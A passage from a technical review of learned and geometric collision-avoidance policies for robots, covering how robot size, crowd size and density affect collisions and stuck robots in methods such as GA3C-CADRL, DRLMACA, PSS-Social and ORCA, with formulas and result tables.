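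The policy would also misjudge distances if the scanner's position differed between training and testing. Suppose the policy trained with a scanner on the robot's rim and Everett and colleagues tested it with one at the centre. An obstacle touching the front of the robot would have given a reading of zero in training but would give 0.5 m in testing, so the policy would overestimate the space ahead by half a metre. If the positions were reversed, obstacles ahead would look 0.12 m nearer than they are, and the robot would be slightly too cautious. The code for Everett and colleagues' open-source simulator may show whether the positions differed.

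### Why larger neighbours are easier

At the same distance between centres, a larger neighbour's surface is closer to the scanner and fills more of the view. When the centres are 2 m apart, a neighbour of radius 0.12 m spans about 7 degrees, or roughly 20 of the 512 laser distances. A neighbour of radius 0.5 m spans 29 degrees, or about 82 distances. The scan therefore gives the network the information it needs to leave more room around the larger body.

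The policy may still misinterpret its scans. The second stage of training included walls and other static obstacles, so the policy had encountered wide surfaces, but every moving body was a disc of radius 0.12 m. A large robot approaching the scanner looks like a moving piece of wall. The policy may also rely on the neighbour to yield as robots did in training, but a neighbour that misjudges its own size yields too little.

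One demonstration by Fan and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of unfamiliar neighbours. Six disc-shaped robots running the policy met two rectangular ones that drove in straight lines at a fixed high speed without reacting to other robots. All six discs got around them, although training had included no rectangular robots and no uncooperative ones. However, this was only a single illustrated run.

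Results from mixed teams are harder to interpret because a large robot can make an error and still avoid a collision when a small one gives way. In Long and colleagues' team, the two discs of the training type had no error in their readings and could make room for robots that came too close. When every robot is large, as in Everett and colleagues' test, all of them make the same error and none compensates. Long and colleagues do not give the sizes of the other robots. Those in Fan and colleagues' team were similar in size, so the policy would fail to account for only a small part of a robot's radius. The demonstrations are decent evidence that the policy tolerates odd shapes, but they provide little evidence about how it handles a robot much larger than those in training.

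The physical robots test the effect of a robot's own size somewhat better. They are 46 cm squares, so each extends 0.23 m from its centre to its sides and 0.33 m to its corners. This leaves 0.11 m of body beyond the training disc unseen at the sides and 0.21 m at the corners. Pairs of these robots swapped places and crossed paths without colliding, and Fan and colleagues report that a warehouse test ran for more than thirty minutes without a fault. These results agree with the simulated test at twice the training radius, where few robots failed and the unseen margin was 0.12 m, close to the 0.11 m at the physical robots' sides.

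But these robots ran Hybrid-RL, which divides the laser distances by 1.25 when an obstacle is near, making everything look closer. The larger robots that Fan and colleagues drove through pedestrian crowds were also slower, with top speeds between 0.4 and 0.7 m/s compared with 1 m/s in training, so they had more time to correct a bad pass.

Long, Liu and Pan had four agents cross a circle, first at equal sizes and then with one of them enlarged, and the enlarged agent swung wider than before. This probably comes from a step after the network, so it could happen even if the network has no information about the agent's size. The network chooses a group of similar velocities, and the program samples several velocities from that group, calculates how close each would bring the agent to an obstacle, and takes the one with the most clearance. If even that one leads to a collision, the program slows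 the agent down. The program needs the size of the agent's body to detect a collision. So the experiment shows that a laser-based system can adapt to a larger body when an ordinary geometric calculation takes its size into account, but it does not test the network alone.

### What GA3C-CADRL receives

GA3C-CADRL gets the robot's size several times over. Everett and colleagues convert the state of the scene into coordinates centred on the robot, which leaves four numbers for the robot itself: its distance to the goal, preferred speed, heading and radius. Each neighbour adds seven more, namely two for position, two for velocity, its radius, the distance between the two centres, and the sum of the two radii. The gap between the bodies is then simply one input minus another:

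$$g = \tilde{d}_a - (\tilde{r} + r)$$

where $\tilde{d}_a$ is the distance between the centres and $\tilde{r}$ is the neighbour's radius.

The network already receives both radii separately, but its recurrent part processes the neighbours one by one before the robot's own four numbers enter. Without the sum of the radii, this part would have to condense the whole crowd into a fixed-length summary with no information about the robot's size. The summary should depend on that size, because a neighbour 0.9 m away is harmless to a small robot but may already be touching a large one. Everett and colleagues do not report a version without the sum, so its contribution is unknown.

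The policy was trained on radii from 0.2 to 0.8 m and preferred speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s, which were chosen to resemble pedestrians. The larger radius in the comparison, 0.5 m, is the midpoint of the radius range and was also assumed for four small flying robots. DRLMACA had trained on one size, and 0.5 m was probably far from it.

The comparison is therefore no evidence that GA3C-CADRL extrapolates to unfamiliar sizes. A test at 1.0 or 1.2 m would have been informative because it would have put GA3C-CADRL in a position more like DRLMACA's.

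SA-CADRL's good result is no better as evidence of extrapolation, because Everett and colleagues do not give the radii on which it trained. It also takes radii as inputs and supplements its network with a collision check, which projects the neighbours one second ahead using the actual radii. The check therefore uses the right sizes even if the network estimates travel time poorly for an unfamiliar body. ORCA also uses radii explicitly in its formula, and Everett and colleagues enlarged them by 5% to reduce collisions from rounding errors. The laser-based network has no explicit radius to adjust in this way.

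### Three ways to be wrong about size

A policy can fail on a larger robot because its inputs do not include the robot's size, because that input never varied in training, or because it varied over too narrow a range. These failures may look the same in the robot's behavior, but they require different fixes.

If a policy cannot observe its robot's size, training it on many sizes does not solve the problem. Suppose a laser-based policy is trained on robots with radii from 0.2 to 0.8 m, each with a central scanner, and receives no input for the radius. A reading of 0.9 m would mean 0.7 m of room for the smallest robot and 0.1 m for the largest, but the policy would have to respond to both the same way. To keep the largest robot safe, it would have to treat every robot as if its radius were 0.8 m. The smallest robot, which is 0.4 m wide, would then not enter any opening narrower than 1.6 m.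 Reinforcement learning would more likely produce a compromise, with some collisions for large robots and needless detours for small ones.

Fan and colleagues' policy learned to rely on other constants in the same way. It was trained at ten decisions per second, but that rate is not one of its inputs. When they slowed the rate in tests with ten robots, collisions rose sharply below three decisions per second. At that rate, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels more than 0.33 m between decisions, compared with 0.1 m in training. When they raised the top speed from 1 to 3 m/s, the plain policy's failure rate climbed quickly, and about 20% of robots got stuck at 3 m/s. Neither test isolates the effect of the learned constants, because slow reactions and high speeds make the task harder for any policy. Failures in the speed test could also come from unfamiliar inputs, since the network receives its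 current speed but had never encountered values above 1 m/s.

Adding the radius as an input would not help if every training robot still measured 0.12 m. A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, so its total includes the term

$$w r + b$$

If $r$ is always 0.12, training affects only the value of $wr + b$. Many combinations of $w$ and $b$ give the same value, and the network's random starting weights largely determine which one it learns. At a radius of 0.5 m, the term shifts by $0.38w$, an amount unrelated to avoiding collisions.

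Fan and colleagues divide each input by its standard deviation over training, which would be zero for a radius that never changed. Software usually adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, in which case a new radius would reach the network as an enormous value.

Everett and colleagues observed something similar with the number of neighbours. They built versions of their network with room for six or eight agents but trained them in scenes with at most four. Some of the inputs therefore never held a real neighbour, and training did not teach the network to use them sensibly. The researchers described the performance of these versions as "awful" and left them out of their results for larger groups.

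A robot with a radius of 1.2 m would fall outside GA3C-CADRL's training range. The sum of two radii never exceeded 1.6 m in training, and two such robots would give 2.4 m. The network needs only a simple subtraction to account for size, and this might still work somewhat beyond the training range. But the recurrent part of the network passes its inputs through functions that flatten out at large values, so beyond some size it may barely distinguish between large robots of different sizes. GA3C-CADRL succeeded with 40 agents after training with at most ten, but this does not show that it can handle larger robots, because each neighbour in a larger crowd can still have a radius within the training range.

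DRLMACA does not observe its own radius, and it was trained on robots of only one size. Adding the radius as an input would not help unless the training sizes also varied, because the network could not learn how size should affect its actions. Varying the sizes without adding the input would leave the policy with one compromise behavior for all of them. Retraining the policy with each change alone and with both, then testing the three versions on the same cases at 0.5 m, would show how much of the failure comes from each cause.

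## Why more agents can break a policy

Adding agents to a scene gives a policy more neighbours to take into account and, if the floor stays the same size, puts them closer together. Tests often change both at once, but the effects differ. More agents at the same density mostly change the input of a policy that receives a list of everyone in the scene. Higher density leaves less room to manoeuvre, which makes the task harder for every method, including those that use no training.

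Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, estimate how many neighbours a robot has to deal with at once. For a roughly even crowd of density $\rho$, the expected number within a distance $d$ of the robot is

$$\mathbb{E}[n(d)] \approx \rho\,\pi d^2$$

This formula does not include the total number of agents. If the number of agents and the floor area both grow tenfold, the robot still has the same number of close neighbours.

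Everett and colleagues enlarged the floor for their biggest groups so that adding agents would not automatically make the crowd denser. The table shows the effect on their main comparison. The last column excludes the robot and does not account for the edges of the floor.

| Agents | Floor | Neighbours in the list | Crowd density (per m²) | Neighbours within 2 m, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
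| 4 | 8 × 8 m | 3 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 × 8 m | 5 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 8 × 8 m | 7 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 12 × 12 m | 9 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Each agent in the ten-agent cases has three times as many neighbours as in the four-agent cases, at almost the same density, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the number of agents. The eight-agent cases are nearly twice as dense as the ten-agent cases.

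Changing only the number of robots has little effect on a laser-based policy, because its input has the same length in any scene and excludes robots beyond the scanner's 4 m range. Fan and colleagues trained such a policy with at most 58 robots, then ran it on 100 robots with random starts and goals, and all of them arrived without a collision. This was a single illustrated run, but the result is expected if each robot's surroundings resembled those in training.

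### How extra neighbours reach the network

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbours varies. Designers of agent-level policies have handled this in several ways, each with its own weakness when a crowd is larger than those in the training scenes.

One way to handle a varying number of neighbours is to reserve a slot, or fixed block of inputs, for each one up to some maximum. The nearest neighbour fills the first slot, the next nearest fills the second, and dummy values fill the rest. If a policy has eight slots but trains with at most four neighbours, its last four slots hold only dummy values throughout training. A fifth neighbour then puts real data into the fifth slot for the first time.

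SA-CADRL avoids unfamiliar slots by using only the nearest three neighbours, but a fourth neighbour then has no influence until it becomes one of those three. Everett and colleagues kept to three because training became unreliable with more than four agents in the scene. In a test where six agents swapped sides, one SA-CADRL agent headed into the middle until an oncoming agent entered its nearest three, then made an escape manoeuvre and went around the outside. GA3C-CADRL agents, which received all five neighbours, formed pairs to pass each other. The SA-CADRL agents still arrived sooner in that test, so using fewer neighbours isn't always worse.

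GA3C-CADRL's recurrent network starts with a summary of all zeros and updates it with the numbers for one neighbour at a time, from farthest to nearest. The final summary has the same length however many neighbours there are, so an extra neighbour adds another update instead of a new input. Everett and colleagues suggest that the network learns a general way to combine one more agent with a summary of the others, which would explain why it can handle more agents than it was trained with.

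Each update can overwrite part of the summary. Because the network reads agents from farthest to nearest, it mainly loses information about distant agents, which matter least. But in a scene with 40 agents it makes 39 updates, compared with at most nine in training, so the summary could be unlike any that the later layers have received before.

Attention is another way to handle a list of any length. The network calculates a score for each neighbour, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the neighbours' data in proportion to those weights. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, use attention to combine messages that the agents send each other. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the score that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, the weight is

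$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \ne i} e^{\alpha_{i\ell}}}$$

Since the weights add up to one, every extra neighbour takes some weight from the others. Suppose one neighbour on a collision course has a score of 3 and the others, all harmless, have a score of 0. The dangerous neighbour gets 91% of the weight when there are 3 neighbours in total, 77% when there are 7 and 35% when there are 39. Zhang and colleagues call this dilution and consider it one reason attention-based policies fail in dense crowds.

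Dilution depends on the gap between the scores, so it isn't inevitable. With a score of 6, the dangerous neighbour would keep 91% of the weight even among 39. Such a large gap helps little when a network trains with few neighbours, but it helps more when the network trains in crowds.

There is little evidence that dilution causes failures. Zhang and colleagues tested two published crowd policies, SARL, which uses attention, and DS-RNN, which uses a related graph structure. With 11 pedestrians, SARL reached the goal without a collision in 47% of episodes and DS-RNN in 44%. With 21 pedestrians, those rates fell to 10% and 12%. Both policies had trained with 11 pedestrians, so something other than an unfamiliar crowd size caused them to fail in more than half of those episodes. Zhang and colleagues report that SARL's original tests used about 0.1 pedestrians per square metre, less than a tenth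 of the density in their own tests. No experiment varied the attention mechanism while keeping everything else the same.

### Slots that were always empty

The problem with padded slots is better documented, and input normalisation makes it much worse. Many training programs rescale each input $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ it had during training:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

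The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An input that always holds the same dummy value has zero variance, and its normalised value is exactly zero throughout training. Each weight's update is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on this input keep their random starting values.

Suppose the dummy value for a neighbour's position is 10 m and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. When a real neighbour appears at 1.5 m, the normalised input jumps from 0 to −85,000 and passes through weights that training has never adjusted. Some programs cap normalised values, but then the network receives the same capped value for neighbours at 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

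The problem is milder for slots that are only sometimes empty. If a slot holds a real neighbour in one in six training episodes, most of its variance comes from the difference between real and dummy values. With a dummy value of 10 m and real coordinates that vary by about 1.2 m, a neighbour that moves one metre changes the normalised input by only 0.27, compared with 0.83 for a slot that is always full.

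Zhang and colleagues designed the PSS-Social policy to avoid these distortions. They simulate one robot in a 3 × 3 m arena with pedestrians that follow a fixed rule. Each training episode has a random number of pedestrians, from 11 to 16, so that the normaliser's statistics cover a range of crowd sizes. The network has a fixed number of slots for pedestrians, sorted by distance, but the program fills them only up to a cap and puts a dummy value in the rest, in both training and testing. A few summary numbers, such as how many pedestrians are within certain distances, describe the wider crowd, and the program clips them to fixed ranges.

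The researchers then removed the cap, the sorting or both. The table gives the percentage of 500 episodes at each crowd size in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. Crowds of 17 or more are larger than any in training.

| Slots | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, with cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Sorted, no cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
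| Unsorted, with cap | 39.0 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Unsorted, no cap | 39.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that extra agents can break a policy through its input alone. At each crowd size, the robot faces the same density in both rows, so density does not explain the difference in success. With 17 pedestrians, one more than the training maximum, the success rate is 94% when the extra pedestrian is left out of the network's input and 25% when it is included.

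The two rows are identical up to 15 pedestrians and differ at 17, which implies a cap of 15 or 16. The match to the decimal place suggests that both rows come from the same trained networks. Without sorting, a slot may hold a close neighbour one moment and a distant one the next, and the policy performs badly even at crowd sizes used in training.

Experiments by Everett and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their networks with unused slots failed after training with at most four agents, but recovered after further training with up to ten, which filled every slot. They performed about as well as the version with room for four, and in some cases slightly worse. All slots share one set of weights for processing a neighbour's data, so the untrained part was presumably the next layer, which combines the slots.

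The input that Zhang and colleagues call density-invariant still depends partly on crowd size, because one of its summary numbers is the number of pedestrians divided by the number of slots. If all training crowd sizes are equally common, a crowd of 21 puts this ratio 4.4 standard deviations above its training mean, unless clipping reduces it. A slot that was never filled in training produces far more extreme values. The researchers trained every learned policy on varied crowd sizes, so their results don't show how much this variation contributed by itself.

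### Penalties that add up

More neighbours can also distort what a policy learns by changing its reward. Some designers penalise the robot for every neighbour that comes too close and add up the penalties. By the formula above, the average number of pedestrians within 1 m rises from 3.8 to 7.3 as the crowd in the 3 × 3 m arena grows from 11 to 21. The total penalty roughly doubles, even if no pedestrian comes closer than before, while the reward for reaching the goal stays the same. Training in such a crowd therefore favours keeping away from people over making progress.

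This affects only training, because a finished policy no longer receives rewards. It also depends on the reward formula. Everett and colleagues base their penalty on the nearest neighbour alone, so the penalty for a near miss never exceeds 0.1, however large the crowd.

Zhang and colleagues do add up the penalties, but they multiply the total by a factor $\eta$ that shrinks as more pedestrians gather around the robot. In simplified form, they give each situation a score, or potential:

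$$\Phi = -w\,d_{\text{goal}} - \eta(n)\sum_i C(d_i)$$

Here $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal, $w$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of pedestrians nearby, and $C(d_i)$ is the penalty for a pedestrian at distance $d_i$. The extra reward at each step is the change in this potential, with a small discount. The robot gains reward when it approaches the goal or moves away from nearby pedestrians, and loses reward when it moves closer to them.

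With 21 pedestrians, the policy succeeded in 79.6% of episodes without the extra reward, 80.4% with unscaled penalties and 86.4% with scaled ones. With 11 to 15 pedestrians, the three versions differed by at most about three percentage points. The penalties therefore seem to help in unfamiliar crowds only when they are scaled. The evidence for this is moderate, because results varied between the five random seeds and the gain from scaling is about 1.7 times its standard error. The cap on slots had a far larger effect.

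### More agents at nearly the same density

Everett and colleagues ran 500 random cases for each number of agents, in which agents had different radii and preferred speeds. GA3C-CADRL succeeded in more than 95% of cases for every group size up to 10. SA-CADRL rarely failed with up to four agents, but its success rate fell below 80% in larger groups, with more failures from agents getting stuck than from collisions. They report that GA3C-CADRL failed three to four times less often than SA-CADRL with 6, 8 and 10 agents, so the worst failure rates must be close to 5% for GA3C-CADRL and 20% for SA-CADRL.

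A case counts as failed if any agent fails, so some increase was inevitable. Four agents form 6 pairs and ten form 45. On the larger floor, routes are 1.5 times as long but the area is 2.25 times as large, which makes each pair about a third less likely to meet. A ten-agent case should therefore have about five times as many encounters as a four-agent case. SA-CADRL failed in 2% of four-agent cases in the comparison by radius, and five times as many encounters would raise that to about 10%. Its actual failure rate with ten agents was around twice that, so it probably handled each encounter worse than it did with four. GA3C-CADRL failed in 0 to 1% of those four-agent cases, which would rise to 0 to 5% with ten agents, close to its actual rate. The estimate is rough, partly because the agents in the comparison by radius all had the same preferred speed.

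Higher density doesn't explain SA-CADRL's decline, because GA3C-CADRL's advantage over it kept growing with the number of agents even though the ten-agent area was much less dense than the eight-agent one.

Everett and colleagues trained a version of GA3C-CADRL that had the same network structure as SA-CADRL, including its limit of three neighbours. Although trained with at most four agents, it did far better than SA-CADRL in large groups, so the limit doesn't explain SA-CADRL's weaker results there either. They attribute the difference to SA-CADRL's assumption that neighbours keep their current velocity, which becomes less realistic as more agents react to one another. Replacing the three neighbour slots with a recurrent network improved results only slightly more with six and eight agents.

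In these tests, training with more agents helped more than letting the policy take in more neighbours. GA3C-CADRL first trained with two to four agents for about 1.5 million episodes, until the average reward levelled off. A second phase of about 0.4 million episodes, with two to ten agents, improved performance a lot in large groups and somewhat in small ones. Because the reward had already levelled off, the gain probably came from the larger groups and not simply from more training. After the second phase, the version with room for only four agents did about as well in large groups as the recurrent one.

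Everett and colleagues then tested the policy with more agents than it was trained on. All agents reached their goals in ten trials with 20 agents, and about 99% did in the 40-agent trials described earlier. The recurrent network therefore still worked with about four times as many neighbours as it had ever processed in training. The paper doesn't give the floor size for these trials, so it isn't clear whether the agents were also closer together than in training.

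Koirala and Campbell tested a similar increase at a smaller scale. Their policy imitates an expert from the CADRL family that has access to every agent's state. The policy itself receives only the nearest neighbour's position and velocity, and must get everything else from the messages. They trained it in scenes with four agents and tested it with four, six and eight. The share of agents that reached their goals without a collision fell from 97% with four agents to 92% with eight. For six agents, they show only how success changed during training, where it improved along with the other two.

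This is only weak evidence that attention copes well with more than twice as many neighbours, because the eight-agent scenes may have been no harder than the four-agent ones. More agents should not make the task easier, yet some of the other versions did better with eight agents than with four. Success rose from 31% to 52% without messages, and from 79% to 83% for a simpler policy that copies the expert and uses attention to combine messages. Each result also comes from only ten scenes, repeated with four random seeds, and the researchers don't state the size of the floor.

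Fan and colleagues placed between 4 and 20 robots on a circle and sent each robot to the opposite point. They used larger circles for larger groups to keep density around 0.2 robots per square metre. The table shows the percentage of robots that arrived without a collision.

| Robots (radius of circle) | NH-ORCA | RL policy | Hybrid-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2.5 m) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 (3.5 m) | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
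| 12 (4.5 m) | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 (5 m) | 80.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 (6 m) | 78 | 98.3 | 100 |

NH-ORCA had the exact position and velocity of every robot, whereas the learned policies had only their laser scans. Yet NH-ORCA lost 22 percentage points, while the plain learned policy lost less than two.

All the robots head for the centre at the same time, so average density is misleading. If they drive straight at equal speeds, 4 robots of radius 0.12 m would touch at 0.17 m from the centre, but 20 would touch at 0.77 m. Larger groups therefore have a much worse jam to resolve. NH-ORCA's success rate depends heavily on the layout. With 15 robots, it was 81% on the circle but about 96% between random starts and goals.

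The circle test also suits the learned policy. The policy's training included groups of up to 58 robots crossing circles of various sizes, and the test's average density was only a quarter of that in training. The result therefore shows how well the policy performs on a hard problem similar to those in its training, but not whether it works with numbers of robots it wasn't trained on.

### Less room for each robot

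Fan and colleagues tested the effect of density directly by placing 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 robots on a 7 × 7 m floor, which raised the density from 0.4 to 1.2 robots per square metre. The failure rates of NH-ORCA, the RL policy and Hybrid-RL all rose. Both learned policies failed and collided much less often than NH-ORCA, and Hybrid-RL failed least often. The researchers report the rates only as plotted curves.

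The RL policy got stuck least often at 0.8 robots per square metre, close to the average in training, and more often in both sparser and denser scenes. This suggests that the policy depends on its training density, because if only difficulty mattered, it should have got stuck least often in the sparsest scene. Fan and colleagues interpret this as slight overfitting. The policy also tends to wander near its goal, which adds to its stuck rate, so that rate doesn't reflect crowding alone.

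Such densities are unusual in tests of a single robot among pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues list ten earlier methods for crowd navigation, eight of which had been tested at no more than 0.4 pedestrians per square metre. They trained their own policies at densities up to 1.8 and tested them at 1.2 to 2.3. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. LSTM-RL is a recurrent policy that takes the same nearest neighbours as input as PSS-Social does, but it trains without the extra reward.

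| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |

Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of more than 60 percentage points over learned alternatives. Their claim holds against SARL and DS-RNN in crowds larger than any in training, but the lead over LSTM-RL, which shares most of the input design, never exceeds 13 points. PSS-Social's failures are mainly collisions. The robot reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, so with 21 pedestrians it must have collided on the way to its goal in at least 11% of episodes.

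ORCA's losses come partly from freezing, which the researchers measure as the share of time steps in which the robot moves slower than a set threshold. ORCA freezes more often as density rises, though the researchers show this only in a plot. PSS-Social's freezing rate stays below 1%.

Unlike these tests, *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) compares an attention-based policy trained in a sparse crowd with the same policy trained in a dense one. The researchers trained one copy with 5 pedestrians in a circle of radius 4 m and another with 20 pedestrians in a circle of radius 6 m, then tested both copies in both scenes. The second scene has four times as many pedestrians, but the density rises only from 0.10 to 0.18 per square metre. Each result is an average over ten sets of 500 episodes.

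| Method | 5 pedestrians: success (collisions / timeouts) | 20 pedestrians: success (collisions / timeouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 5 | 92.9% (6.6 / 0.5) | 68.0% (31.2 / 0.8) |
| Trained with 20 | 96.3% (3.7 / 0.0) | 87.0% (12.9 / 0.1) |
| ORCA | 95.7% (4.3 / 0.0) | 74.4% (21.8 / 3.8) |

The copy trained with 20 pedestrians did 9 points worse in the larger crowd than in the smaller one, which gives some idea of how much harder the larger crowd is. The copy trained with 5 did another 19 points worse in the larger crowd, and that gap comes from its training. The copy trained with 20 also did better than the other copy in the smaller crowd. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a variant trained to avoid abrupt changes in curvature. It succeeded in 70.5% of episodes with 20 pedestrians after training with 5, and in 90.2% after training with 20.

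### Whether learned policies are the fragile ones

Geometric methods have no training data, so they cannot suffer from distribution shift. It is tempting to conclude that they are the safer choice when a crowd may turn out larger than expected. These experiments don't support that conclusion in general:

| Test | Method | Success in the smallest crowd | Success in the largest crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
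| Fan and colleagues, 4 to 20 robots | NH-ORCA | 100% | 78% |
| | RL policy | 100% | 98% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 5 to 20 pedestrians | ORCA | 96% | 74% |
| | Trained with 20 | 96% | 87% |
| | Trained with 5 | 93% | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 11 to 21 pedestrians | ORCA | 95% | 75% |
| | PSS-Social | 96% | 86% |
| | PSS-Social without the cap | 96% | 2% |

ORCA, the geometric method, lost 20 to 22 points in all three tests. Learned policies with suitable training and inputs lost less. Even the policy trained with only 5 pedestrians lost only 25 points, not much more than ORCA in the same test.

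The comparisons probably make the geometric methods look somewhat worse than they are, because all three come from developers of learned policies. ORCA is sensitive to its settings. Everett and colleagues found collisions in more than half of their ten-agent ORCA cases until they enlarged the radii by 5%. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the pedestrians ignore the robot, but ORCA relies on each neighbour to do its share of the avoiding. However, the tests by Zhang and colleagues gave ORCA exact positions and velocities, an advantage it would not have on a real robot.

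Learned policies, unlike ORCA, can fail abruptly as the crowd grows. ORCA's success rate declines steadily, so tests in moderate crowds give some warning of how it will perform in larger ones. Without the cap, PSS-Social succeeded in 95% of episodes with 15 pedestrians but only 25% with 17, and no test within its training range would have revealed the problem.

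## Why some methods collide and others get stuck

Collisions and stuck robots often come from different parts of a method. A robot that rejects every move with a predicted collision has few options in a tight space, so it slows down or stops. A robot without such a check keeps moving, and its mistakes end in contact. The table lists each method's rule and the failures that researchers counted. The links between rules and failures are largely inferred, because few experiments have changed only the rule.

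| Method | How it picks a move | Failures in tests |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | The allowed velocity closest to the preferred one | Mostly collisions, some stuck agents |
| SA-CADRL | The velocity with the best score one second ahead | Mostly stuck agents |
| DRLMACA | A speed and turning rate straight from the network | Both kinds with small robots, nearly all collisions with large ones |
| GA3C-CADRL | The most probable of about a dozen moves | Few of either kind |

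### ORCA takes the nearest allowed velocity

Jur van den Berg and colleagues introduced ORCA in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Each agent starts from a preferred velocity, which normally points straight at its goal. For each neighbour, it then works out which of its own velocities could lead to a collision within a time horizon, which Everett and colleagues set to 5 seconds.

Suppose agent A is on course to hit agent B, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it. A makes half of this change and relies on B for the other half. A may therefore only choose a velocity $\mathbf{v}$ that satisfies

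$$\left(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}\right)\cdot\mathbf{n} \ \ge\ 0$$

where $\mathbf{v}_A$ is A's current velocity and $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of length one in the direction of $\mathbf{u}$. On a plot of all possible velocities, this condition draws a straight line and forbids everything on one side of it, so each neighbour removes a half-plane. From what remains, as Long, Liu and Pan summarise the method, the agent takes the velocity closest to its preferred one:

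$$\mathbf{v}^{+} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}\ \text{allowed}} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}^{pref} \rVert$$

Suppose two robots of radius 0.5 m drive straight at each other, each at 1 m/s, with their centres 4 m apart. If neither turned, they would touch after 1.5 seconds. To avoid this, they have to turn their relative velocity at least 14.5 degrees away from the line between their centres, because the sine of that angle is the sum of the radii divided by the distance, or 1/4. The smallest change in relative velocity that achieves this is 0.5 m/s. If the robots split it equally, each changes its own velocity by 0.25 m/s and then drives at 0.97 m/s, 14.5 degrees to one side. Robots of radius 0.2 m would turn by only 5.7 degrees.

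The two large robots pass with their centres exactly 1 m apart, so they graze each other. Whenever the preferred velocity is forbidden, the nearest allowed one lies on the edge of the allowed region, which leaves no spare room. A rounding error or a slightly late turn is then enough to cause a collision. In the comparison by radius, all of ORCA's two-robot failures were collisions, at both sizes.

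ORCA also depends on the neighbour doing half of the manoeuvre. If B drove on without reacting, A's initial turn would leave their centres only 0.5 m apart as they passed. A repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still make up the difference, but it has less time and distance to do so.

### When ORCA has no allowed velocity

In a crowd, the half-planes may have no velocity in common. ORCA then takes the velocity that breaks the conditions least, measured by the worst single violation:

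$$\mathbf{v}^{+} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \max_{j}\ d_j(\mathbf{v})$$

Here $d_j(\mathbf{v})$ is the distance by which $\mathbf{v}$ lies on the forbidden side of neighbour $j$'s line, and the search covers only speeds the agent can reach. The preferred velocity does not appear in the expression, so the goal does not affect the agent's movement until room opens up.

For example, a robot of radius 0.5 m stands still while four neighbours of the same size approach from the north, south, east and west. The gap between the robot's body and each neighbour's is 0.5 m and closes at 0.2 m/s, so they would touch after 2.5 seconds, inside the 5-second horizon. To delay contact to 5 seconds, each closing speed must fall by 0.1 m/s, and the robot is responsible for half of that reduction. It must therefore move west at 0.05 m/s or more to meet the condition for the eastern neighbour, and east at 0.05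 m/s or more to meet the condition for the western one. The conditions for the northern and southern neighbours conflict in the same way. No velocity satisfies all four, and the best compromise is to stand still, which breaks each condition by 0.05 m/s.

From this position, the same rule can leave the robot stuck or lead to a collision, depending on its neighbours. If they also run ORCA and have room to slow down, they approach ever more slowly and never touch the robot, but everyone gets stuck if their goals lie on the far side of the group. If they are pedestrians who ignore the robot, they collide with it after 2.5 seconds, because the compromise still keeps it stationary.

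The published results fit this reasoning, although none of them include how often ORCA ran out of allowed velocities. Zhou and colleagues tested ORCA among pedestrians who ignored the robot, and in the larger crowd it collided more than five times as often as it timed out. Long, Liu and Pan report that ORCA agents block one another in some highly symmetric scenes unless the time horizon is chosen carefully. They add that changing the protective radius around each agent requires retuning all the other settings.

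Fan and colleagues sent two groups of robots through a narrow corridor in opposite directions, and NH-ORCA failed with many collisions. NH-ORCA needed a separate route planner to handle the walls, and that planner ignored the other robots, so the result doesn't test the NH-ORCA rule on its own. In the open circle tests, NH-ORCA traded speed for safety, with its robots averaging 0.82 to 0.88 m/s, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 m/s for the learned policy.

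### SA-CADRL looks one second ahead

SA-CADRL's value function estimates how good an arrangement of agents is, so the method needs a further step to turn that estimate into a movement. For each candidate velocity $\mathbf{u}$, the program moves the agent forward by a time $\Delta t$ at that velocity. It moves every neighbour forward by the same time at its current velocity. This gives a predicted arrangement $\hat{\mathbf{s}}_{\mathbf{u}}$, and the agent takes the velocity with the highest score:

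$$\pi(\mathbf{s}) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}}\ \left[\, R_{col}(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{u}) + \gamma^{\Delta t\, v_{pref}}\; V(\hat{\mathbf{s}}_{\mathbf{u}}) \,\right]$$

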